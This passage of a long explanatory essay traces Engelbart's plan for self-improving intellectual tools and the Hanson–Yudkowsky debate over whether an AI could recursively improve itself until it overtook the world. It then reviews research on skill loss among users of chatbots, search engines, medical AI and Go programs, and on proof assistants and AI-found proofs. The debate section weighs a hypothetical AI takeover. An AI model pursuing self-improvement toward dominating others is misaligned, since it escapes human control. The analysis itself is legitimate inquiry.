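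| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds | 6 |

He then asked what civilization would be like if every pen were as unwieldy as a brick. He thought governments and merchants would keep different records, and fewer people would bother with long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments. In a later explanation, quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Research Forms* (2024), he called it happenstance that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do.

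The timings show only that people write more slowly with a pencil attached to a brick when they haven't practised. Engelbart's inference about civilization is a guess, and people can find ways around a bad tool. The Romans, for example, did arithmetic with pebbles instead of numerals. Still, it's hard to believe that anyone would have written a work as long as Plato's *Republic* at six words a minute.

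### A team that improves its own tools

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, whose improvement is fairly easy to judge because a program either works or doesn't. The researchers would also be writing programs, so better programming tools would speed up their own research. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. Four to six people would develop tools for the programming their research required, then use those tools to develop the next ones. They would pursue the quickest gains first. Later, a separate group would turn the results into systems for other professions.

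Engelbart saw no particular reason why intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as travel had since the days of horses and sailing boats. In a fictional part of his report, a researcher called Joe shows a visitor around a future laboratory. He estimates that three people working together with the computer are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it.

Engelbart had earlier wanted careful experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he argued that if the tools worked, the improvement would be obvious. He thought the team should become more scientific only if it saw no clear gains after a year or so. This was a sensible way to build things quickly, but it meant that nobody had to measure how much each set of tools helped with the next, the figure needed to calculate *k*, the feedback factor.

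### What the laboratory built

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, became one of the laboratory's main sponsors. Licklider had joined ARPA in 1962 to run its computing research. Over the next few years Engelbart's team built the oN-Line System, or NLS. Its users wrote on a screen, in outlines that they could collapse to the headings. They could also link a passage in one document to a passage in another, much like links between web pages today.

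Engelbart explains in *The Mouse and the Desktop* that people who work with a screen need a way to tell the computer which object they mean. His answer was the mouse, which his colleague Bill English first built in 1964 as a small wooden box on wheels. With the other hand, the user could type on a chorded keyboard, or keyset, by pressing several keys at once, like a chord on a piano, to enter a character.

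The team also made tools for its own programming, including a language called MOL940, so at least part of the regenerative plan went ahead.

In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In 90 minutes he edited text, followed links and held a video conference with colleagues who worked on the same document from the laboratory, about thirty miles away. Charles Irby recalls in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that he came without knowing what to expect and was "completely blown away".

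Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, according to the economist Robin Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). English and several others went to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which developed the mouse further before Apple and then the rest of the industry took it up. SRI sold NLS to Tymshare later in the 1970s.

Mice, links, on-screen editing and video calls eventually spread almost everywhere, but the keyset did not. In the 1962 report, Joe's keyset could send more than a thousand different signals with each hand, enough to give every common word its own stroke, and Joe claimed to write 180 words a minute. The keyset the team used had one key per finger. Five keys give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, enough for an alphabet but too few to give every common word its own stroke. *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human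 Intellect"* (Sitaker, 2018) cites anecdotes that put its top speed at about 50 words a minute.

Sitaker points out that stenographers regularly type faster than Joe and criticizes Engelbart for keeping to a design he had chosen before doing any experiments. A stenographer needs both hands, though, and the keyset left one free for the mouse.

### Why the plan stalled

One explanation is that Engelbart asked people to learn too much. He thought of training as part of the system, and expected users to practise until they were skilled. In the 1980s, personal computer makers competed to sell machines that people could use almost at once. Sitaker thinks this difference over training made Engelbart's later work less and less relevant to the rest of the field. He also notes that Engelbart never said in the 1962 report who would provide the training.

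That omission may have mattered more than the amount of training. Reading takes far longer to learn than NLS, yet billions of people can read, because schools teach them as children. The Indian children who learned mental abacus also needed three years of lessons. No institution had a reason to teach the keyset to everyone, and few people will spend weeks learning a tool their colleagues don't use.

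The team broke up because it lost its funding, but that doesn't explain why it hadn't pulled ahead after most of a decade. If NLS had made its builders several times as productive, they would have had a strong case for more funding, although sponsors also withdraw for reasons unrelated to results.

The third difficulty Engelbart foresaw was that, left to the market, new equipment would arrive slowly and people would change their habits a little at a time. He hoped an active research programme would speed this up. By Sitaker's estimate, it took 20 years for even office workers to begin adopting his ideas and 40 for society to adopt them broadly. By then, commercial companies were designing the software, often by committee. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Windows Vista shutdown menu. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in it, and after arguing for over a year they produced a couple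 of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

Sitaker also objects that the plan starts from an individual with a problem and includes little about institutions. This is only partly fair. Joe says that the tools will change what groups can do even more than what individuals can, and the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* stresses that technology was never the main focus of Engelbart's research. But the group in the story is three experts who are all delighted with the system, and the report doesn't consider an office where some people would rather not use it. Nielsen makes the related criticism that the report treats problem solving as handling information. He observes that someone deeply committed to a problem often gets further with bad tools than an uncommitted person does with excellent ones.

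### Hanson's question and Yudkowsky's answer

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could rapidly improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools useful for improving one another and planned to keep the improvements to itself until it could dominate most industries. He accepted that such cycles contribute to growth, but thought that they usually run out quickly and that no more than three in history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

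The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying the UberTool plan. Engelbart never wanted to take over the world, but he had almost everything else that UberTool would need. He understood very early that computers could help to improve computers, he knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Two days later Hanson concluded that the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving those tools.

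Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asked why anyone who finds UberTool implausible should believe that one AI mind, or a small team of them, could do better.

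Yudkowsky first answered that a computer might give people a 10% advantage at various problems, but much of the work remains, and a mouse does not design better mice. It would have been different, he said, if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He compared the mouse to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Such a compiler can run on itself and get faster once, but this doesn't make it better at finding improvements. At best, the extra speed might give it time to find a few more. In that case, a compiler that first became 20% faster would then be 24% faster than the original, then 24.8%, and would never pass 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2.

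Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky replied that he meant only improvements that people can reinvest in better tools, and that office work mostly doesn't produce these. He also doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor that people can run entirely from the keyboard.

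In his full reply on 26 November, he argued that Engelbart had focused on the visible part of thinking and overlooked the rest. Someone writing at a typewriter has to retype pages and rearrange paragraphs, and a computer makes this much easier. But most of the labour lies in finding good arguments and good sentences, which the brain does by processes that people can't observe. Suppose Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the intellectual labour of writing goes into retyping and rearranging. Then a tool that he expected to make people 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. For the same reason, no software could turn an average user into another Engelbart.

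Yudkowsky also explained why a small group could not use its tools to get far ahead of everyone else. Suppose that of every 100 improvements a group relies on, it makes one itself and gets the other 99 from outside. If new tools raise its own output by 50%, it makes 1.5 improvements instead of one, so the total rises from 100 to 100.5, a gain of only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought such a small advantage would hardly be noticeable, because universities and companies routinely put obstacles in front of their own scientists that keep them more than 10% below their potential.

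If both reductions apply to the same tool, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2% and then to 0.02%.

Licklider's log, in which routine tasks made up 85% of the work, conflicts less with the argument about hidden labour than it seems to. Licklider recorded only the hours that he regarded as work, whereas Yudkowsky suggested that the hard creative labour "happens in the shower". A task that takes little time can also hold up all the others. Licklider may have needed only a moment to think of comparing those six experiments, but without that idea he would have had nothing to convert or plot.

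Licklider avoided some problems because of the clerical work they involved. A computer would have let him take on those problems, as well as finish the others sooner. Yudkowsky invented the factor of ten. His argument shows how an impressive tool could produce very little feedback, but it doesn't show that NLS did. Hanson's remark that the tools had not made the team radically productive is also an impression rather than a measurement.

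The arithmetic about outside progress is more secure, because any small laboratory depends on the rest of the world for most of what it uses. It also fits Hanson's explanation that tools need many small insights from a large community. The two men therefore agreed that Engelbart's team could not have pulled far ahead of everyone else, but they disagreed about whether the same was true of an AI. Hanson saw no sign that AIs would build on their early gains any better than human teams do, and asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind itself. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how much of the work the improving system does itself. Engelbart's tools left people to write the software, while a mind that could take over more and more of that work, as AI systems have begun to do, would not face the same limit.

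In a follow-up on 27 November, Yudkowsky considered what would have happened if Engelbart had made his own chips and generated his own electricity. More of the progress would then have come from inside the laboratory, but he didn't think using computers to make computers was powerful enough to keep *k* above 1.

### Did the whole industry carry out the plan?

Yudkowsky's point about outside progress applies to a small group, but not to the computer industry as a whole, which makes most of the improvements it uses. Nobody could lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors without computers that run on earlier chips. Programmers use old programming languages to write new ones, and share their work over networks. One could therefore say that Engelbart's plan succeeded, but in the industry as a whole rather than in his laboratory.

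Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that Engelbart had, in one sense, achieved much of what he set out to do, since computer mice came into use around the world. But this happened through a slow, widespread process that merged into ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky also thought that, as of 2008, computers had improved people's thinking less than the Scientific Revolution had.

Sitaker tested Engelbart's forecast on himself in 2018. He estimated that his laptop could multiply about 2.5 million times as fast as Stretch, an IBM supercomputer from the time of the 1962 report. This speed helped enormously with some tasks. Engelbart had written that the 150 most common words make up about half of any normal English text, and Sitaker needed only four minutes to check this against a large collection of texts and find that 95 words were enough. But when he worked out his own ideas, he mostly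 used typed notes, a pencil and paper, as he would have in 1962. He could look things up much faster on the internet, but only if someone else had already found the answer.

One man's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the argument about hidden labour. Computers became millions of times better at arithmetic without making their users nearly that much better at having ideas. If the industry did carry out Engelbart's plan, the loop mainly improved the machines. Even the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* says that people have "barely scratched the surface" of what his work could achieve.

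Nielsen later tried to build a tool of this kind with the software designer Andy Matuschak. Their Quantum Country is an online introduction to quantum computing with questions inserted in the text. Readers answer the same questions again after days, weeks and then months to help them remember what they have read. If it works, they keep the gain after they close the website, which Engelbart did not require of NLS. But the gain is knowledge of quantum computing, and there is little reason to expect it to help them remember or reason about anything else.

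In their 2019 essay "How can we develop transformative tools for thought?", Matuschak and Nielsen treated the project as an early experiment. They found it hard not to be disappointed with the field as a whole, because computers had so far changed human thought much less than language and writing had. They partly blamed economics. A good tool for thought is expensive to invent and cheap to copy, so a company that pays for the research may lose much of the reward to competitors.

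## Calculators, search engines and chatbots: what remains when the tool is taken away

Engelbart wanted people to work better at a computer, so he had little reason to ask how well they worked without one. Teachers do, because students often sit exams without the tools they practise with. Researchers have tested users of calculators, search engines, chatbots and medical AI without their tools. Students who let a chatbot solve their practice problems did worse afterwards, while professional Go players improved once they could learn from programs stronger than themselves.

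### Storing and calculating outside the head

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for physical actions that reduce the mental work a task requires, such as writing a note or typing a sum into a calculator. Norman's shopper offloads by making a list. People tend to offload when it takes less effort than remembering or calculating, which is usually sensible. But skills need practice, and someone who offloads a task practises it less, so Hutchins expected skills that a tool displaces to atrophy.

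Offloading can also free the mind for other things, as Whitehead claimed good notation does. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes an experiment in which students studied one computer file, either saved it or just closed it, and then studied a second. They remembered more words from the second file if they had saved the first. A further study with 48 students found the same benefit, except when they thought the saved file might be lost. People apparently stop holding on to information only if they trust the computer to keep it.

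### Calculators in school

When calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 early studies, most of which compared classes that used calculators in lessons with classes that did not. The calculator classes were better at computation, but there was little sign that they understood the concepts better. Their advantage in computation was larger when they could also use calculators in the test, but a test taken with a calculator is a poor measure of what a student has learned.

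Later reviews also covered tests taken without calculators. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved students' work with pencil and paper, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average students back. In 2003 Aimee Ellington published a meta-analysis of 54 studies, which found that students calculated and solved problems better when they had calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm.

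One reason may be that a calculator does only the arithmetic. A student who wants to know how many eggs are in 17 boxes of 12 must still realize that the problem calls for multiplication. The students in these studies were also still learning to calculate by hand, so the studies can't show what happens when schools cut back on that teaching. Nordmo and his colleagues reportedly blame such cutbacks for part of the fall in Norwegian conscripts' mathematics scores.

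### Search engines and memory

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and her colleagues reported that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. In one experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain". Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled about 30% of them, and those who believed it would save them recalled about 20%. In another experiment, people could name the folder that held a statement 49% of the time but recalled only 23% of the statements. Many writers concluded that we now remember where to find information instead of the information itself.

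That second comparison was unfair because the researchers gave people a reminder when testing memory for folders, by asking where the statement about the ostrich was, but gave none when testing memory for the statements. Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, gave 22 middle-school students reminders for both, and they recalled 35% of the folders and 31% of the facts, which is not a significant difference. However, the students remembered fewer facts labelled as saved (about 14%) than facts labelled as erased (about 25%), though with so few students both results are fragile.

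Other attempts to repeat Sparrow's work have had mixed results. The best-known failure, in 2018, repeated an experiment on attention rather than memory. Sparrow's participants had been slower to name the colour of words like "Google" after hard trivia questions, as if they were already thinking of looking up the answer. Sparrow objected that the 2018 team had changed her procedure and reused computer words from her 2006 experiment that were now obsolete. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) took her objections into account and still found no effect. Its data, from 89 people, were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

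The memory result has replicated better. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* describes a 2021 replication attempt in California that found the effect only when people had first seen in a practice run that the computer saved their work reliably. This fits the experiment with the two files. But Sparrow's participants had no such practice run, so it is unclear why they showed the effect.

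At most, these experiments show that people make less effort to memorize trivia they can look up. They don't show that anyone's memory got worse, because people remembered more when they expected to need the information. Plato's Thamus feared the effects of a lifetime of relying on writing, which an hour-long experiment can't test.

### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Unlike a search engine, which finds facts, a chatbot can do the whole exercise. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of two chatbots or none.

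Both chatbots used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The basic version worked much like ChatGPT. The guarded version had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer. Classes without a chatbot used their notes and textbooks.

Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades. The table gives average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

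| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Basic chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

With the basic chatbot, practice marks rose by 48% and exam marks fell by 17%. The fall of 5.4 marks is a small effect, with an effect size of about 0.2. With the guarded chatbot, practice marks more than doubled, but students did no better in the exam than those with only a textbook.

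The basic chatbot could have harmed students by teaching them mistakes, since GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing results across problems. Where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly, its users got much lower practice marks, but they did not do significantly worse on the matching exam questions. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and they had apparently copied the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, without learning much from them.

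The students with the basic chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the guarded one overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Whether the basic chatbot helps students overall depends on how often they will have it later. It raised their marks by 13.7 while they were using it and lowered them by 5.4 when they were not. The gain and loss cancel out if students have it for about 28% of future problems, and above that their average mark goes up. A student who always had the chatbot, as Otto always has his notebook, would gain the full 13.7 marks. But this calculation treats each problem separately, whereas a student who hasn't learned this term's mathematics will find next term's harder to follow, with or without help.

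### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with American adults. Some participants could use an assistant based on GPT-5 while they solved problems. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions, so its mistakes can't explain the results. A participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

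| Task | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone beforehand without help, and the effect was less than half as large.

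People who had used the AI were also more likely to skip problems, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In the reading experiment they skipped 8%, compared with 1% in the other group. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort. Annoyance could also explain it, since people who have just lost an assistant that did everything may not feel like working for the same flat payment. The researchers tried to allow for this by taking away the other group's worked solutions to three easy problems, but that is a much smaller loss.

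In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because those who asked for them may have been more able or more motivated in ways the first test didn't measure. The people who had the assistant and ignored it must have been, since they solved 89% after doing the same unaided work as those who never had it.

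Other recent studies have mostly found similar results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who had AI while learning an unfamiliar code library understood it less well afterwards. It also cites a 2024 study that found no loss or gain of skill after the AI was taken away. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomly varied the price of help, but people chose whether to buy it, and weaker solvers may have bought more.

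*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for the same effect outside the laboratory, in millions of student interactions with a commercial mathematics platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT was released. It uses differences in how easily students could hand a problem to a chatbot and in whether they were supervised, and concludes that AI reduced both the time they spent on problems and how much they learned.

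The simplest explanation for these results is that people who copied answers missed the practice that others got. The results don't show that people lose a skill they already have, because the students in Turkey took the exam straight after practising and Liu's participants had used the assistant for at most 15 minutes.

### Doctors who had done it for decades

Experienced professionals already have skills they could lose. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations, and they had practised for 28 years on average. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The date of an examination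 determined whether the AI was used, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive when there are none.

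In those same three months, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Dependence on the AI alone wouldn't explain this, because dependent doctors should have done at least as well as before while it was on. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. However, the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it may be due to chance.

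*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Okumura and colleagues spent three years following doctors at a single centre where half of the examination rooms had such a system. A commentary on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Loss of skill among doctors is plausible, but one study of 19 doctors, whose result has several other possible explanations, is not enough to establish it.

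### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have had programs far stronger than themselves since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals study with them but play their matches without them, so match records show how well they play unaided. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The researchers had a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after each move the player made and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the player's decision.

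According to Scientific American, the quality of Go players' decisions stayed about the same for 66 years and began to rise after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also found that players more often made moves nobody had played before in the same position. Such moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

There is no comparison group of professionals who never saw a Go program, but after 66 years with little change, the timing of the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The measure favours players who imitate programs, since a program does the scoring. Some of the improvement may come from memorizing openings that programs rate highly. Players would keep that gain without the tool, but it would be narrower than better judgement in unfamiliar positions.

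### Answers, feedback and who does the work

A Go program will give its user the best move, just as the basic chatbot gave students the answer. But a professional has to choose every move in a match alone. The program helps afterwards by showing which moves were mistakes and what would have been better. In the Turkish lessons, students could get the answer before trying the problem, so they had no attempt of their own to correct.

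Knowing that they will be tested without a tool is not enough to make people use it well. The Turkish students knew they would take such an exam within the hour and that it counted towards their grades. They still asked the tool for answers, and did not realize how little they were learning. Go professionals, by contrast, have years of experience in studying their own mistakes, and they find out in their next match whether the studying worked.

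The Polish doctors were experts too, but their system marked a growth while they were still looking for it, so they could not learn whether they would have seen it themselves. If the marks appeared only after a doctor had finished examining that stretch of bowel, the same software would give feedback, but the examination would take longer.

This explanation fits the cases, but the cases also differ in many other ways, and only the Turkish experiment randomly assigned people to different kinds of help. Even there, the guarded chatbot both withheld answers and had access to the correct ones, and it only avoided the harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against less than 2% for those who got none. The guarded chatbot may have shown no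 advantage because the Turkish comparison group had textbooks and notes.

People don't necessarily learn more by using a better tool. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used GPT-4 and those who used its weaker predecessor. A stronger model makes an exercise easier to finish, but what students learn depends on how much of the work they do themselves.

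None of these experiments tested whether people improved at unrelated tasks. The Go players show the clearest gain without the tool, but their better moves do little to improve the next generation of programs, because programs like AlphaGo Zero learn without human games.

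## Computer-assisted proof and what it changed for mathematicians

Go professionals improved by studying programs that play better than they do. Mathematicians got a similar chance to learn in 2026, when AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The topologist William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that mathematicians make progress when people understand mathematics better and think about it more clearly, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". If he is right, the number of theorems can grow much faster than mathematics advances.

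Over fifty years, mathematicians began to rely on computers to check large numbers of cases, verify every step of an argument, and find the argument itself, in roughly that order.

### Four colours and two thousand cases

On any flat map, four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours, as long as each country is in one piece. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. It was the first famous theorem whose proof depended on a computer.

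Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Any map with fewer countries then needs at most four. If this smallest map had a country with three neighbours, one could leave that country blank, colour the rest with four colours, and then give the blank country a colour that its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map has no such country.

A country with four neighbours needs one more step, which Alfred Kempe found in 1879. Its neighbours might be, in order around it, red, green, blue and yellow. If no chain of red and blue countries connects the red neighbour to the blue one, we can swap red and blue in every such chain that starts at the red neighbour. That neighbour turns blue, which frees red for the country in the middle. If a chain does connect them, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap works with green and yellow.

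Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so only the case of five neighbours remained. Kempe thought he had dealt with that case too, but eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's swaps could interfere with each other. Appel and Haken replaced this case with a list of nearly 2,000 larger groups of countries, which they called configurations. They had to show that the smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of these configurations and also that it can't contain any of them, which would prove that no such map exists.

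For the first part, Appel and Haken gave each country a score of six minus its number of neighbours. On any map where three countries meet at every corner, these scores add up to 12. They then moved points between nearby countries by fixed rules. This leaves the total at 12, so some country must still have a positive score, and they built the list from the arrangements of nearby countries that allow this. For the second part, a computer tested whether colourings of the ring of countries around each configuration extend to the countries inside, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. The largest rings had 14 countries and 199,291 possible colourings, treating those that differ only in which colour is which as the same. The computer needed more than a thousand hours.

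Many mathematicians disliked the result. Nobody could check the computer's part by hand, but Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. People also wanted to understand the proof. It shows that all the cases work but gives no simple reason why four colours should be enough. By 1997 another team had cut the list to 633 configurations, still far too many to check by hand. Mathematicians went on to apply the part that Appel and Haken had done largely by hand, the method of moving points around, to other problems.

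### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, recounts how Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013, to prove that computer programs were correct. Here is a proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

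```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are each twice some number, then *a* + *b* is twice some number *k*. The next two lines give the names *m* and *n* to the halves of *a* and *b*. The last line sets *k* to *m* + *n*. It then replaces *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n*, and uses an earlier theorem, `Nat.mul_add`, to turn 2(*m* + *n*) into 2*m* + 2*n*, so that both sides are the same. If the last line had used *m* × *n* instead, the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have rejected the proof.

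The command `rw` is a program that works out the small steps of a substitution. Lean then checks these steps with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each inference follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. A bug in `rw` can therefore waste the author's time but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

A bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, could cause it to accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers advise people to run important proofs through several independently written kernels, because the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. When AI systems became good at finding such bugs in 2026, he wrote another checker, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a false proof.

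No checker can verify that the theorem is the one its author meant. If someone left out the "2 *" in the third line above, the theorem would be only that *a* + *b* equals some number, and Lean would accept a proof of that too. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger worry than bugs. Someone still has to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

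### What people gained from checking

Thomas Hales turned to proof assistants because human referees could not finish checking his work. In 1998 he announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's conjecture that no stacking of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof combined some 250 pages of text with huge computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then rewrote the argument in enough detail to formalize it, and in 2014 he and about twenty collaborators finished checking it with two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. This removed the referees' remaining doubt, but few people would say that it explained why no stacking is denser.

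Peter Scholze learned more from having a proof checked by computer. In December 2020 he asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about the foundations of analysis. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but he was not quite sure of the proof and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers in what Scholze called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They checked the part that worried him within six months and the whole theorem by July 2022.

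The proof was correct, but Scholze said he had not understood why it worked until the volunteers formalized it. They had to work through the geometry of convex shapes, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. This work made Scholze realize that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin also found a simpler construction that could replace a difficult result from topology.

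Scholze said his earlier trouble was that he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM". Lean shows users what they may assume at each point in a proof and what is left to prove, so it relieves working memory much as paper does in long multiplication. But Scholze also came to understand his own theorem better, and he can use that understanding without Lean. He is one exceptional mathematician reporting on his own experience, and the volunteers' questions may have helped him as much as the software did.

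Checking also makes it easier for strangers to work together. In November 2023 Terence Tao and three colleagues proved a conjecture about sets of numbers, and Tao divided the proof into small lemmas that anyone could claim. About 25 people formalized it in three weeks. His next project, which was much larger, was to determine which of 4,694 simple laws about an operation on two things imply which others. One such law is the commutative law, *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*. Commutativity does not imply associativity, for example. If *x* ∘ *y* is the average of *x* and *y*, swapping *x* and *y* makes no difference, but (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 is 2 and 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) is 1. Volunteers and their programs answered all 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another in Lean between September 2024 and April 2025.

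Coauthors of an ordinary paper have to trust one another, because one person's mistake can ruin everyone's work. In Tao's projects, Lean checked the proofs, so he could accept a lemma from someone he had never met. Contributors had to understand only their own lemma. The group could therefore prove more than any one member understood, as in Muthukrishna and Henrich's collective brain.

### Proofs found by AI in 2026

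According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. He adds that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. More famous problems were solved in the next two months.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*, one would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that this error never gets much larger than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 here. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper.

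The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Hales's referees had needed four years to become 99% certain of his proof, while one kernel needed less than 28 minutes for Alpöge's, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

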